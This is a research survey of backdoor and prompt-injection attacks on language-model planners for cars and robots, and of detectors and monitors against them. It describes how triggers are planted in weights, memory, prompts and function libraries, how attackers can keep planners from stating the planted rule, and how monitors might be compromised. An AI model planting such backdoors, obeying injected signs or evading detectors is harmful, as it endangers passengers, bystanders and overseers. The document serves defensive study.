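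A sign can be both a prompt injection, because its words give the model an instruction, and an adversarial example, because its colours exploit a quirk of the model's vision. In one example, GPT-4o ignored a sign telling the car to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, but followed the same words in different colours. In the drone task, attacks succeeded 6.3% of the time with optimised colours and badly chosen words, 25.5% with plain colours and well-chosen words, and 72.8% with optimised colours and well-chosen words.

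A backdoor's trigger can also be an adversarial example. In their robot-arm attack, Huang and colleagues first used a program to shape the trigger object so that it would influence a frozen model, then trained the backdoor. The comparison test would have to measure the object's effect on a clean model, because only the additional effect on the backdoored model could be attributed to the backdoor.

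### Cases that depend on the definition

Researchers disagree about which components an attacker has to alter for an attack to count as a backdoor. Some use the term only for a rule in a model's weights, while others use it for a rule in any component that persists, including a prompt, a memory or a function library.

In their paper on contextual backdoors, Liu and colleagues first give the usual description of a backdoor attack, in which the attacker poisons the training data so that the model learns a shortcut from trigger to target. They then argue that this description predates large language models, which are mostly too expensive to retrain or available only as online services, so their own attack poisons demonstrations instead. In *STEPTRIGGER*, a study of rough ground as a trigger, Zhang and colleagues explicitly take the broad view that a backdoor relies on an association established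 in advance, through training or persistent instructions, while a jailbreak manipulates the input at the time of use.

*AgentPoison* alters only records in the planner's memory, but Chen and colleagues still call it a backdoor. Ordinary poisoning makes a system worse in general, whereas they require answers without the trigger to stay correct. The driving results meet that requirement. A planner with a clean memory should ignore the trigger phrase, but the study doesn't report testing one for comparison.

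Whether poisoned demonstrations count as a backdoor depends on whether they persist between sessions. They do if a company includes them in the prompt it uses for every customer. If someone pastes them into a single conversation, they disappear when it ends, and the case is closer to a prompt injection. A broad definition of backdoors could reasonably require that the altered component still be in place in a session where the attacker does no more than supply the trigger.

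A function library can contain either sabotage or a backdoor. *FuncPoison* is sabotage because its readings are always false, so it is never dormant. The slow-driving function in the contextual attack does harm only when the camera detects a dog, which makes it a backdoor, and conventional software security would call it one even if no language model were involved.

The same reasoning applies to the malicious system prompt that Obidov and colleagues gave to a legged robot, since every customer of that service would get the same rule. An owner might be able to extract the prompt, as Robey and colleagues did with the Go2's full system prompt. But a dishonest supplier could instruct the model not to output the rule, so an answer without it would be weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

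The same road sign can be a prompt injection for one car and a backdoor trigger for another. Suppose a sign makes 20% of intact planners and 90% of altered ones turn left, and that neither kind turns left without it. Then $B$, the sign's additional effect on altered planners, is 70 percentage points, and the other 20 points are due to ordinary prompt injection. If intact planners ignore the sign, it is purely a trigger, even if it looks like an instruction.

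| Case | Altered beforehand? | Does an unaltered system respond? | Persists in the system? | Normal without the trigger? | Narrow view | Broad view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | No | Yes | No | Yes | Jailbreak | Jailbreak |
| Written sign, intact model | No | Yes | No | Yes | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
| Adversarial patch | No | Yes | No | Yes | Adversarial example | Adversarial example |
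| Rule in the weights | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Backdoor | Backdoor |
| *AgentPoison* | Yes, records | Probably not; untested | Yes | Yes | Poisoned memory | Backdoor |
| Poisoned demonstrations in a shared prompt | Yes, prompt | Probably not | Yes | Mostly | Poisoned prompt | Backdoor |
| *FuncPoison* | Yes, function library | No | Yes | No | Sabotage | Sabotage |
| Function with a hidden condition | Yes, function library | No | Yes | Yes | Software backdoor, not a model backdoor | Backdoor |
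| Malicious system prompt | Yes, prompt | Probably not; untested | Yes | Mostly | Malicious instruction | Backdoor |
| Sign that only an altered model follows | Yes, weights | No | Yes | Yes | Backdoor | Backdoor |

The narrow view is more precise, because a rule in the weights is much harder to find than a sentence in a prompt, and using one word for both can hide that difference. But a supplier can move the same rule from the weights to the prompt without changing how the robot behaves, and it would be odd to stop calling it a backdoor. For planners built from many parts, the broad view is more useful as long as people also name the part, as in "a backdoor in the retrieval memory".

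Some attacks start as prompt injections and then become backdoors. If a robot reads a malicious notice and stores the text in its memory, the stored text may act as a backdoor in later sessions, even after someone removes the notice.

### Responsibility and remedies

The categories differ in who could have prevented the harm, which is a separate question from who is legally liable. In a jailbreak, the person giving the command usually wants the harmful result, and the robot's maker could have limited its actions. With a misleading sign, the user may have made a reasonable request. The person who put up the sign is to blame, and the developer could have stopped the planner from treating any text in view as an order. With a backdoor, both the user and the developer who assembled the planner may be victims of someone further up the supply chain.

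These attacks also leave different evidence. A log of the conversation should reveal a jailbreak, and saved camera images should reveal an attacker's sign, unless the attacker used a screen and cleared it afterwards, as Burbano and colleagues suggest. A backdoor's trigger may look harmless in both records. Investigators would therefore need the exact weights, prompt, memory and functions in use at the time, and an operator could destroy them by updating the system straight after an accident.

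Defences against jailbreaks focus on what the model agrees to do. In *BadRobot*, Zhang and colleagues tested two on LLaVA-1.5, an open model. A program that compared the robot's words with its actions reduced the success rate of the attack that exploits mismatches between them from 36% to 21%, but barely affected the attack that uses innocent-sounding requests (60% to 58%). Further training on simulated physical experience reduced the success rate of innocent-sounding requests to 49%, but increased that of the role-playing attack from 40% to 46%. Neither defence would obviously help against a backdoor in a car, where the passenger's request is harmless and the model's explanation can match the dangerous manoeuvre.

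A planner could avoid prompt injection by ignoring all text in its surroundings, but then it would also miss real signs. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) shows both errors in edited street scenes. In one, a driving model followed a billboard's instruction to turn right, and in another it drove past a sign saying the road was closed. The paper proposes judging whether a sign is relevant before acting on it, and with this protection the model drove straight on in the billboard scene. These are single examples, so they don't show how often the remedy works. Burbano and colleagues also argue against accepting instructions only from authorised people. That could work in a household but not on a public road, where a car has to respond to a stranger directing traffic around roadworks.

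To remove a backdoor, the owner has to repair or replace the altered part. If the rule linking the trigger to the behavior is only in the memory, deleting the poisoned record is enough, whereas retraining the model would leave that record in place. In the retrieval attack of Jiao and colleagues, the memory supplies the trigger phrase but the weights contain the rule. Deleting the records therefore leaves a model that will still respond to the phrase if it arrives by another route.

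A wrong diagnosis can lead an operator to choose a fix that doesn't work. An operator who mistakes a prompt injection for a backdoor might pay to replace GPT-4o with another supplier's model that follows the same kind of sign. If the problem is a backdoor but the operator treats it as a prompt injection, they might remove the sign and put the car back on the road with the backdoor still in its planner.

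## Detecting a backdoor before and during operation

An owner can search for a backdoor before a planner goes into service or watch for it to activate during operation. The owner has time to search thoroughly before deployment but does not know what the trigger is. When the trigger appears during operation, it leaves evidence, but a detector may have less than a second to act on it.

Detectors also raise false alarms. Suppose a share $\pi$ of situations contain the trigger, and a detector flags a share $d$ of those and a share $f$ of the ordinary ones. The probability that an alarm is genuine is then

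$$\Pr(\text{trigger}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

Attackers usually choose rare triggers, so even a small $f$ can make most alarms false.

### Input text and images

ONION is a filter that looks for words that don't belong in a text. It uses a language model to measure perplexity, which is how surprising the model finds the text, and then leaves out one word at a time to see how far the perplexity falls. The score of word $w_i$ in the text $q$ is

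$$s(w_i)=\text{PPL}(q)-\text{PPL}(q\setminus w_i)$$

The filter can in principle detect a trigger that is a rare phrase. It is unlikely to detect a trigger that is a described scene, because every word of "a grey bin blocks the lane" is normal in a traffic description.

Jiao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring words from the planner's input. The undefended figures match those of their backdoored GPT-3.5 planners on nuScenes.

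| Words removed | Word attack, success | Word attack, clean accuracy | Scene attack, success | Scene attack, clean accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 1× |
| 1 | 100% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 7.9× |
| 5 | 80% | 74% | 80% | 64% | 8.0× |
| 10 | 24% | 64% | 76% | 60% | 7.7× |

Removing ten words stopped most word attacks but also led the planner to make five fewer correct decisions in 50, probably because some of those words were needed for the decision. The scene attack succeeded only one fewer time in 50. It is unclear why the word attack still worked so often after five deletions. The filter may have removed other unusual words first, or part of the trigger phrase may be enough to activate the backdoor.

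The running time hardly depends on how many words the filter removes, so scoring the words must take most of the time. An eightfold delay would be hard to accept in a moving car. The same check might be practical for text that doesn't change from second to second, such as stored driving records, which an owner could scan overnight.

Liu and colleagues tried ONION on 20 requests containing the trigger words of their contextual attack, and it identified two. The requests asked the model to compare pictures, and the triggers were colour words such as "red", which are common in such requests. In *LoRAScan*, however, Obidov and Guo (2026) tested the filter on chatbots, and it rejected 72.1% of prompts with a trigger and 5.6% of clean ones. How well it works therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker chose an odd phrase as the trigger.

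Simple filters for camera images have done worse. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compressed the images or added random noise to them before passing them to an OpenVLA robot model with the BadVLA backdoor. The robot still failed in every triggered run. The noise also lowered its success rate on the longest ordinary tasks from 94.0% to 85.0% because it damaged information the robot needed.

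### Demonstrations, instructions and retrieved records

Owners can read the examples in a prompt or the records in a memory, but poisoned ones may be hard to spot. In Jiao and colleagues' retrieval attack, each poisoned record is true apart from an odd phrase. Owners can instead dilute the poisoned examples by adding clean ones, which doesn't require knowing the trigger.

Jiao and colleagues put one poisoned record in the prompt and added clean examples. PaLM 2 mostly returned to normal decisions with two clean examples, but GPT-3.5 still made the attacker's decision almost every time with ten. Clean examples don't remove the trigger phrase from the prompt or the planted rule from the weights, so they can only reduce the rule's effect on the answer. The test doesn't show why they worked so much better on PaLM 2.

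Adding up to eight clean examples lowered the contextual attack's success rate only from 95.2% to 80.6%, although dilution should work better against this attack because its backdoor exists only in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that more examples would help, but they could not test this because of the model's limit on prompt length. Deleting the attacker's examples would work better, but in this scenario the supplier has put them in a part of the prompt that users never see.

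Liu and colleagues also gave the user a program that selects the most relevant examples from the attacker's pool. Poisoned examples made up 42% of its selections. If the pool was half poisoned, as in their main experiments, choosing at random would have done almost as well. The attack still succeeded 87.6% of the time. Selecting by relevance removes few poisoned examples because the attacker writes them to resemble ordinary requests.

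Another easy measure is to tell the planner to behave safely. For the household robot in *BEAT*, an instruction not to take harmful actions reduced the success rate of the knife attack from 77.9% to 64.7%. But in a separate test, using a GPT model to reword the robot's standing instructions without changing their meaning reduced the rate almost as much, to 65.9%. The warning may therefore have worked mainly by altering a familiar prompt rather than by making the robot more cautious. Further training on clean data reduced the rate to 0%.

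### Generated programs

The program a planner writes is easier to check than the planner's weights, since people and software can both read the program before the robot moves. Checking it could reveal any trigger condition written into the program itself. In the contextual attack, however, the program contains only a call to a function with a harmless name, and the condition is inside that function.

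Liu and colleagues ran a scanner for backdoors in Python code on 20 generated programs for the picture-comparison task, and it flagged one. Five developers with three to five years of Python experience also reviewed programs. They missed every defect until they could read the hidden function, and then they caught 65%. Checking each program with the code open took them 15.4 minutes on average.

The 65% figure is hard to interpret because the reviewers apparently saw no clean programs, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Ordinary mistakes would further complicate a real review. Liu and colleagues note that language models occasionally write faulty programs, such as one that loops forever, even when no one has poisoned their examples.

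Fifteen minutes is far too long to spend reviewing the program for every request to a household robot, but the owner doesn't need to review every program so thoroughly, because the dangerous code is in the function library, which changes less often. If each function took as long to check as one of these programs, a library of 50 would take about 13 hours, and later reviews could cover only what an update had changed. Liu and colleagues say full access to the code is often impractical. This is true for users, but a company selling a robot could require its suppliers to provide the code.

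### Weights and adapters

Detectors that inspect weights look for statistical signs of a planted rule. According to Obidov and Guo, the earlier tool PEFTGuard is trained on labelled examples of clean and backdoored adapters to tell them apart. It works without knowledge of the trigger, but it classifies the adapter as a whole, so an owner who gets a warning has to discard the adapter or find another way to make it safe.

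LoRAScan instead checks each prompt while the adapter is in use. In the adapter's term $BA$, the matrix $A$ compresses the information at each point in the text into a few numbers before $B$ expands it again. Obidov and Guo found that a trigger tends to produce unusually large values in this compressed form, concentrated at a few words. If $M$ is the largest value anywhere in the prompt and $\bar a$ is the average, they measure the spike as

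$$s=M\log\left(1+\frac{M}{\bar a}\right)$$

A prompt with a peak of 8 and an average of 1 scores about 17.6, while a prompt with a value of 8 at every word scores about 5.5. A narrow spike therefore scores higher than generally high activity.

Before deployment, LoRAScan runs 40 clean prompts and selects the 5% of the adapter's locations where this score varies least. For each new prompt, it then averages the standardised scores from those locations and rejects the prompt if the average is too high. In tests on 75 adapters for five chat models, it rejected 98.5% of triggered prompts and 3.4% of clean ones. It rejected only 54.9% of triggered prompts when it used a random 5% of locations, and 81.2% when it used all of them.

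None of the 75 adapters belonged to a driving or robot planner. Their backdoors made models answer harmful requests, refuse harmless ones or insert negative remarks. The triggers were words and phrases, so the results are most relevant to word attacks like the one Jiao and colleagues carried out on LLaMA-2, which also used an adapter. A scene trigger might not produce the narrow spike that LoRAScan detects, because its meaning is spread across ordinary words. Obidov and Guo leave multimodal models to future work.

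The false rejections would also matter more in a car than in a chatbot. DiLu makes one decision for each second of driving, so a 3.4% false rejection rate would interrupt it about 120 times an hour. If the scores of clean prompts had followed a normal distribution, the threshold should have rejected only about 0.1% of them, so the 40 prompts evidently didn't capture the full variation. Calibrating on driving descriptions might help, because they resemble one another much more than general chatbot requests do.

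LoRAScan needs a separate adapter and access to the model's internal values. A supplier who merges the adapter into the weights removes the separate signal. A customer using GPT-3.5 through an online service can't run the check, although the service's operator could. Obidov and Guo also warn that an attacker might train an adapter to avoid spikes. LoRAScan also wouldn't detect a malicious system prompt, like the one that made a legged robot stop, because it involves no adapter.

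Checking a robot model's weights is no easier. Fu and colleagues tested an audit of weight changes on an OpenVLA model containing the BadVLA backdoor, and 99.9% of attacks still succeeded.

### Internal activity in robot models

Robot models that output movements directly write no program and often no reasoning, so recent detectors monitor their internal activity. A simple detector of this kind failed on *BEAT*. The researchers used an algorithm to sort the model's final internal state at each decision into one of two groups, hoping that one group would contain the malicious decisions. The suspicious group included 45% of the malicious decisions but also 35% of the ordinary ones, so the method was barely useful.

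TrustVLA, the method of Fu and colleagues, looks for a more specific sign. At each layer of the model, it estimates an uncertainty for every part of the camera image:

$$u=\frac{V}{E+2V}$$

Here $V$ is the number of tokens the model can output, and $E$ is the total evidence for them at that point. In ordinary scenes, the values vary across the image. In the backdoored models that Fu and colleagues examined, a trigger made the values nearly uniform in the late layers and unusually varied in an early one. TrustVLA raises an alarm when the combined pattern falls outside the range measured in clean runs.

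TrustVLA then looks for the trigger among small areas of the image that gain importance in the model's last layers. It hides each area in turn and recalculates the alarm score. If hiding an area brings the score back to normal, TrustVLA paints over that area and lets the robot continue. Otherwise, the system enters a fail-safe state. On OpenVLA backdoored with BadVLA, this raised average success on triggered tasks from 0% to 90%, while success on clean tasks stayed at 97%.

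The method assumes that the trigger occupies a small, separate part of the image. Fu and colleagues exclude whole-image filters and triggers that cannot be separated from the objects in the task, and promise at most a safe stop in those cases. A knife the robot has been asked to wash would be such a trigger, since painting over it would also make the task impossible. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) presents another defence of this kind, which reconstructs the visual information inside a robot model.

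*TMT* (2026) describes a detector with fewer assumptions about the trigger. One part learns what the model's internal representation of the image and instruction normally looks like. The other learns how this representation normally changes between neighbouring layers. If $H_\ell$ is the representation at layer $\ell$, $\sigma_\ell$ a scaling constant and $g$ the learned predictor, the prediction error is

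$$e_\ell=\left\lVert g(H_\ell)-\frac{H_{\ell+1}-H_\ell}{\sigma_\ell}\right\rVert^2$$

Either part can raise an alarm. Training requires only runs without the trigger, which the owner can collect from the suspect model itself.

The researchers compared their detector with ten others on three attacks against OpenVLA-OFT. BadVLA makes the robot fail, and GoBA redirects it towards another goal when a particular box is on the table. DropVLA opens the gripper when the instruction contains "carefully" and the image contains a red dot. The table gives the share of triggered runs, then of clean runs, that each detector flagged. RND, a general method for spotting unfamiliar situations, uses only the robot's physical state here.

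| Detector | Test tasks | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TMT | Familiar | 100% / 1.6% | 95.4% / 0.6% | 100% / 1.3% |
| TMT | New | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |
| TrustVLA | Familiar | 100% / 0.2% | 18.6% / 22.2% | 10.0% / 21.9% |
| TrustVLA | New | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| RND | Familiar | 99.2% / 3.4% | 85.8% / 3.4% | 60.0% / 4.4% |
| RND | New | 1.4% / 8.6% | 0.6% / 37.4% | 16.8% / 30.4% |

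New tasks are difficult for detectors because they look abnormal, as attacks do. RND worked fairly well when its training had included every task, but it could not distinguish an unfamiliar task from an attack. TrustVLA detected the attack it was designed around and almost nothing else. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TrustVLA, because the competing detector's developers adapted and calibrated TrustVLA themselves.

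The new detector's figures also warrant some caution. The paper describes the comparison as post hoc, so the researchers may have settled some details after seeing results. On new tasks, most DropVLA detections came from the part that follows changes between layers. That part must first select which layers to watch, using a run that the other part has already flagged as an attack on a familiar task. If a robot first met its trigger during an unfamiliar task, the detector would not yet have selected those layers.

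False alarms would still outnumber real ones in most homes. If one task in 1,000 contained the GoBA trigger, only about one alarm in 100 would be genuine, given the detection rates for new tasks. Alarms may also come too late. For DropVLA, the average delay was almost six decisions after the trigger appeared, which could matter if the robot is holding a knife when its gripper opens.

On a real robot arm running π0.5, the detector flagged every GoBA run and no clean runs across two new tasks. RND, which had failed in simulation, got the same score, so this test was probably too easy to distinguish a good detector from a poor one. The test included at most 60 clean runs, so even with no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be about 5%.

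### Stated reasoning

Reading a planner's written reasoning, when there is any, would expose some of these backdoors. The scene-triggered planners of Jiao and colleagues cite an invented law about grey bins in front of the car. The robots in *BEAT* justify switching tasks by saying the scene satisfies the "KNIFE law". No driving manual or household instruction contains such rules, so a person or a second language model comparing the reasoning with the planner's real instructions should notice them.

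It is hard to get the planner to write the rule before it causes harm. A test with a blue bin could do this for Jiao and colleagues' planners, but *BEAT*'s fully trained robots wrote no malicious reasoning in any run without a trigger. Reading their explanations would therefore not reveal the backdoor unless the test home contained a trigger, such as a knife.

An attacker could also train the planner not to name the rule. In one version of the scene attack, the planner gave only plausible reasons for accelerating, which a reader would probably take for poor judgement. But that version activated in 72% of near-miss scenes, compared with 12% for the version in which the planner was trained on near-misses and stated the rule. For GPT-3.5 at least, the attacker had to choose between a backdoor whose rule appeared in the planner's output and one that activated far too often.

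*BEAT*'s training on pairs of images might avoid this choice because it directly teaches the model to distinguish triggered scenes from ordinary ones. But its robots still mention their rule, so the experiments don't show whether the backdoor would remain as precise if they didn't.

Reading a planner's reasoning does not help detect a backdoor whose rule is outside that reasoning, as in the hidden function of the contextual attack or the added module of TrojanRobot. Models such as OpenVLA and π0.5 output no explanation of their movements, and a driving model's explanation may not match its trajectory.

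### Behaviour

A check on behaviour can in principle respond to any trigger, provided that the resulting action looks dangerous. Before deployment, the obvious check is a long test drive. If the trigger scene occurs in a share $p$ of decisions, and these are independent, the probability of missing it in $n$ decisions is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-np}$$

If a backdoor is triggered by a scene that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, testers would need to run 30,000 decisions to reduce the chance of never encountering it to about 5%. At one decision per second, that takes a little over eight hours. For a scene that occurs once in 10 million decisions, the same test would take almost a year of continuous driving. The testers would also have to recognise that a planted rule caused the resulting error.

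During operation, software can monitor the vehicle instead of the planner. Liu and colleagues added a program to their small JetBot vehicle that calculates a driving risk score. If the score exceeds 50, the vehicle stops and cancels its remaining commands. Over 20 test cases, this reduced the contextual attack's successes from 19 to five. Clean performance fell by 10 percentage points, or one more failure in every ten ordinary tasks. Liu and colleagues call this drop slight, but it would frustrate a car's owner. An independent safety controller that can override the planner can also work when the trigger is unknown, because it checks the manoeuvre itself.

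Liu and colleagues designed this check only for dangerous driving, so it would not detect their privacy attack, which leaves the driving unchanged. They also point out that an attacker might compromise the monitor, which is a particular concern if the monitor arrives in the same software update as the malicious function. Stopping the vehicle is the wrong response when the attacker wants it to stop, as in *AgentPoison*.

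## What the reported success rates establish

A 90% attack success rate can mean that a model wrote a certain phrase or that a vehicle hit a box. Researchers use the same term for four outcomes:

- Wrong text: the written answer contains the attacker's phrase or advice, and nothing acts on it.
- Wrong plan: the model outputs a harmful manoeuvre, waypoint or path in a form that other software could execute, but nothing moves.
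- Wrong final state: in a closed-loop simulation, the car or robot brings about the situation the attacker wanted.
- Physical event: a real vehicle or robot does it.

An attack can fail between any two of these. For example, when *BEAT*'s first training stage was omitted, the robot timed its switch to the attack almost perfectly, but the knife reached the sofa in only 58.1% of triggered runs. Measuring only the switch would therefore have overstated how often the attack succeeded.

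The table sorts the main studies by the outcome they measured.

| Outcome | Study | Model | Triggered trials | Comparison without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Ni and colleagues, objects in the road | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | 1,000 images per object | Yes |
| Text | Wang and colleagues, graffiti and translation | Two small T5-based models | Probably 20 per setting | Yes, probably 180 to 195 questions |
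| Plan | Trigger phrase or grey bin, nuScenes | GPT-3.5, LLaMA-2, PaLM 2 | 50 per model | Yes, but with a different measure |
| Plan | *AgentPoison*, driving | GPT-3.5, LLaMA-3 8B | 250 | Clean accuracy, but no rate of deviating paths |
| Plan | Zhang and colleagues, rough ground | Qwen3-VL | 80 | Yes, 160 cases |
| Final state | *BEAT* | Qwen2-VL-7B, InternVL3-8B, GPT-4o | 100 scenarios per test, though the rates imply another number | Yes, 100 |
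| Final state | Liu and colleagues, household robot and simulated arm | GPT-3.5 | Rates fit 40 and 30 | Yes, for the program but not for the harm |
| Final state | Huang and colleagues, simulated arm | OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, π0, π0.5 | 500 per model | Yes, 500 |
| Physical | Wang and colleagues, TrojanRobot | GPT-4-turbo with an added vision-language model | 18 tasks with each of four vision models | Yes |
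| Physical | Huang and colleagues, real arm | π0.5 | 80 | Yes, 80 |
| Physical | Liu and colleagues, JetBot | GPT-3.5 | 60 | Yes, 60 |
| Physical | Liu and colleagues, test vehicle | GPT-3.5 | 10 | Yes, 10 |

*BadDreamer*, whose trigger is a rider in yellow, belongs with the wrong plans, and its researchers explicitly make no claim about closed-loop planners.

### How much chance could explain

The full-size test vehicle provides the most direct evidence of danger on the road, but it also has the fewest trials. It hit the boxes in 8 of 10 runs with the trigger. A 95% Wilson interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with such a count. For an observed rate $\hat p$ in $n$ trials, with $z=1.96$, the interval is

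$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0.8$ and $n=10$, this is

$$\frac{0.992\pm0.314}{1.384}\approx 0.49\ \text{to}\ 0.94$$

The trigger may cause a collision anywhere from about half the time to nearly always. None of the ten runs without the trigger ended in a collision, which is compatible with a collision rate of up to 28%. The two ranges don't overlap, so it is hard to attribute the whole difference to luck.

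The planner on the legged robot chose the attacker's destination in 61 of 80 triggered cases. Here $\hat p=0.7625$ and $n=80$, and the interval is

$$\frac{0.787\pm0.096}{1.048}\approx 0.66\ \text{to}\ 0.84$$

Eight times as many trials make the range about 2.5 times narrower.

These intervals cover only the chance variation between independent trials of the same kind. Liu and colleagues gave the test vehicle one instruction, and their interval doesn't apply to other instructions, trigger pictures or roads. The legged robot's cases came from recorded walks, where neighbouring moments resemble each other, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

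Small samples also undermine comparisons between attacks. On the smaller of their two models, Wang and colleagues report 86.67% success for graffiti combined with a translated question and 85.00% for the translated question alone. They present this as evidence that the two triggers reinforce each other. If each of the three poisoning levels had 20 triggered items, these rates are 52 and 51 successes out of 60, a difference of one item.

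### Subtracting ordinary failures

When JetBot had to follow another vehicle, the attack succeeded in 18 of 20 triggered runs, but JetBot also hit the vehicle in front in 5 of 20 runs without the trigger.

Suppose JetBot fails by itself with probability $b$, and the backdoor causes failure with probability $h$ in the runs that would otherwise have gone well. The observed rate $r$ is then

$$r=b+(1-b)h,\qquad\text{so}\qquad h=\frac{r-b}{1-b}=\frac{0.90-0.25}{0.75}\approx 0.87$$

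The attack would thus make about 87% of otherwise successful runs fail. The overall failure rate rises by less, 65 percentage points, because a quarter of the runs would have failed anyway. With only 20 runs in each condition, a 95% interval for that increase is about 35 to 81 points.

This calculation assumes that both conditions count the same event. Liu and colleagues define success as malicious behaviour by the agent. If they counted only runs in which JetBot turned towards the picture of the dog, ordinary rear-end collisions would not qualify and the right baseline would be close to zero. They don't make clear whether they did this. A video review by someone who didn't know which runs had a trigger would have helped.

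### Stealth in a robot that rarely works

A loss of clean performance is hard to detect in robots that already complete few tasks, such as the *BEAT* robots and the household robot of Liu and colleagues, which completed 18% of its tasks even without the attack.

A backdoor that spoils one in ten of the tasks a robot could otherwise complete would lower a clean success rate of 95% to 85.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, a buyer would need about 150 trials of each version, with and without the backdoor. The same damage would lower a rate of 18% to 16.2%, which would take about 6,900 trials of each version to detect. If a weak robot scores similarly with and without the backdoor, the test may therefore just have been too small to detect the damage.

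An unreliable robot could also help an attacker, since an owner who is used to failures might overlook one more.

Scores for similarity to reference answers don't measure whether a car would brake in time. Wang and colleagues rely mainly on such scores to conclude that their backdoor improves the driving model's clean performance. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the smaller model's BLEU-1 score, which counts words shared with a reference answer, rose from 62.03 to 65.48, but its score on CIDEr, another similarity measure, fell from 3.20 to 3.07.

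### False alarms over a journey

Ni and colleagues report a false activation rate of 0.3% on real-world images for the red balloon that makes their model recommend sudden acceleration. That seems tiny, but a planner evaluates many scenes. At one decision per second, a ten-minute drive contains 600 decisions, and the expected number of false activations is

$$600\times0.003=1.8$$

If the decisions are independent, the probability of at least one false activation is

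$$1-(1-0.003)^{600}\approx 0.84$$

One second of driving looks much like the next, so false activations would probably cluster, with several on some journeys and none on many others. Clustering wouldn't change the average of 1.8, but that figure does depend on the test images being typical of the drive. On these assumptions, a developer would notice something wrong within a few test drives, unless another part of the car rejected the advice.

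A backdoor can still activate falsely when its reported false-activation rate is zero. Wang and colleagues found no false activations on the smaller model at the lowest poisoning rate. The other percentages in that test suggest it had 195 clean questions, and zero out of 195 is compatible with a true rate of almost 2%. At that rate, a planner that makes a decision every second would have about 70 false activations an hour.

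### Do the results apply to current models?

Many of the planner results come from GPT-3.5 and other models that developers would no longer choose. Whether the results apply to newer models depends on which part of the attack the model has to perform. A newer language model would not change the hidden function in the JetBot attack, although it might be more or less likely to call that function. The success rate of an attack that relies on the model's own reasoning is more likely to change with each generation.

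There is some evidence from newer models. Zhang and colleagues planted their backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and Huang and colleagues redirected a real robot arm running π0.5. There is less evidence for the largest commercial models. *BEAT* could apply only the weaker version of its attack to GPT-4o. *Make Code as Policy Great Again* used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as robot planners but did not plant a backdoor in either.

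The results from Wang and colleagues are too close to support their suggestion that larger models are more vulnerable. Their attack succeeded in 90.00% of trials on the larger model and 86.67% on the smaller. With 60 triggered items per model, that would be 54 successes against 52. Li and colleagues give a better reason for concern, which is that a backdoor can teach a robot model an action it could not perform before, so the attacker isn't limited to the original model's abilities.

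A proper test would put several generations of models into the same planner, with the same poisoned examples and closed-loop tasks. It would also need a version of each model fine-tuned on clean data, and near-miss scenes as well as triggered ones. About 80 triggered trials per model would usually be enough to distinguish an 80% success rate from a 60% one. The researchers would also have to record whether the fine-tuning provider rejected the poisoned data, since a model that is easy to poison in a laboratory may be harder to poison through a service that screens training data.

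### Vehicles and robots in service

The attacks matter in practice only where a language or multimodal model influences what a machine does. Waymo says its model plays only a limited role. NVIDIA has tested Alpamayo-R1 on real roads, but those tests don't show that customers drive cars that use it.

Some companies give the model more control. In 2025, the Chinese car maker Li Auto began supplying customers with a vision-language-action driving model whose output, according to the company, becomes the car's trajectory. The same year, the robot maker Figure described Helix, a system in which a vision-language model interprets the scene and the instruction, and a smaller, faster model moves the robot's upper body. Unitree's Go2, the robot dog that Robey and colleagues jailbroke, is also on sale.

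A backdoor in the Go2's language model would resemble the planner attacks in the table, while one in Li Auto's or Figure's models would be closer to the attacks on robot arms. None of the experiments attacked these companies' driving or manipulation models, so the reported success rates don't measure the risk to customers.

### What a lack of known cases means

The researchers planted the backdoor themselves in all of these experiments. The studies report no confirmed backdoor in a vehicle or robot in commercial service, but they did not inspect deployed fleets for one, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that no such backdoor exists.

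Even a thorough search of public records might miss a real case. Suppose there are $k$ backdoored products, and for each one the probability that somebody finds the backdoor, confirms it and publishes the finding is $r$. If the discoveries are independent, the probability that the public hears of none is

$$(1-r)^k$$

With ten such products, that probability is about 60% if $r=5\%$ and about 0.1% if $r=50\%$. The absence of known cases would therefore be reassuring only if backdoors were likely to be discovered, and they probably aren't, because a triggered failure can look like an ordinary driving error.
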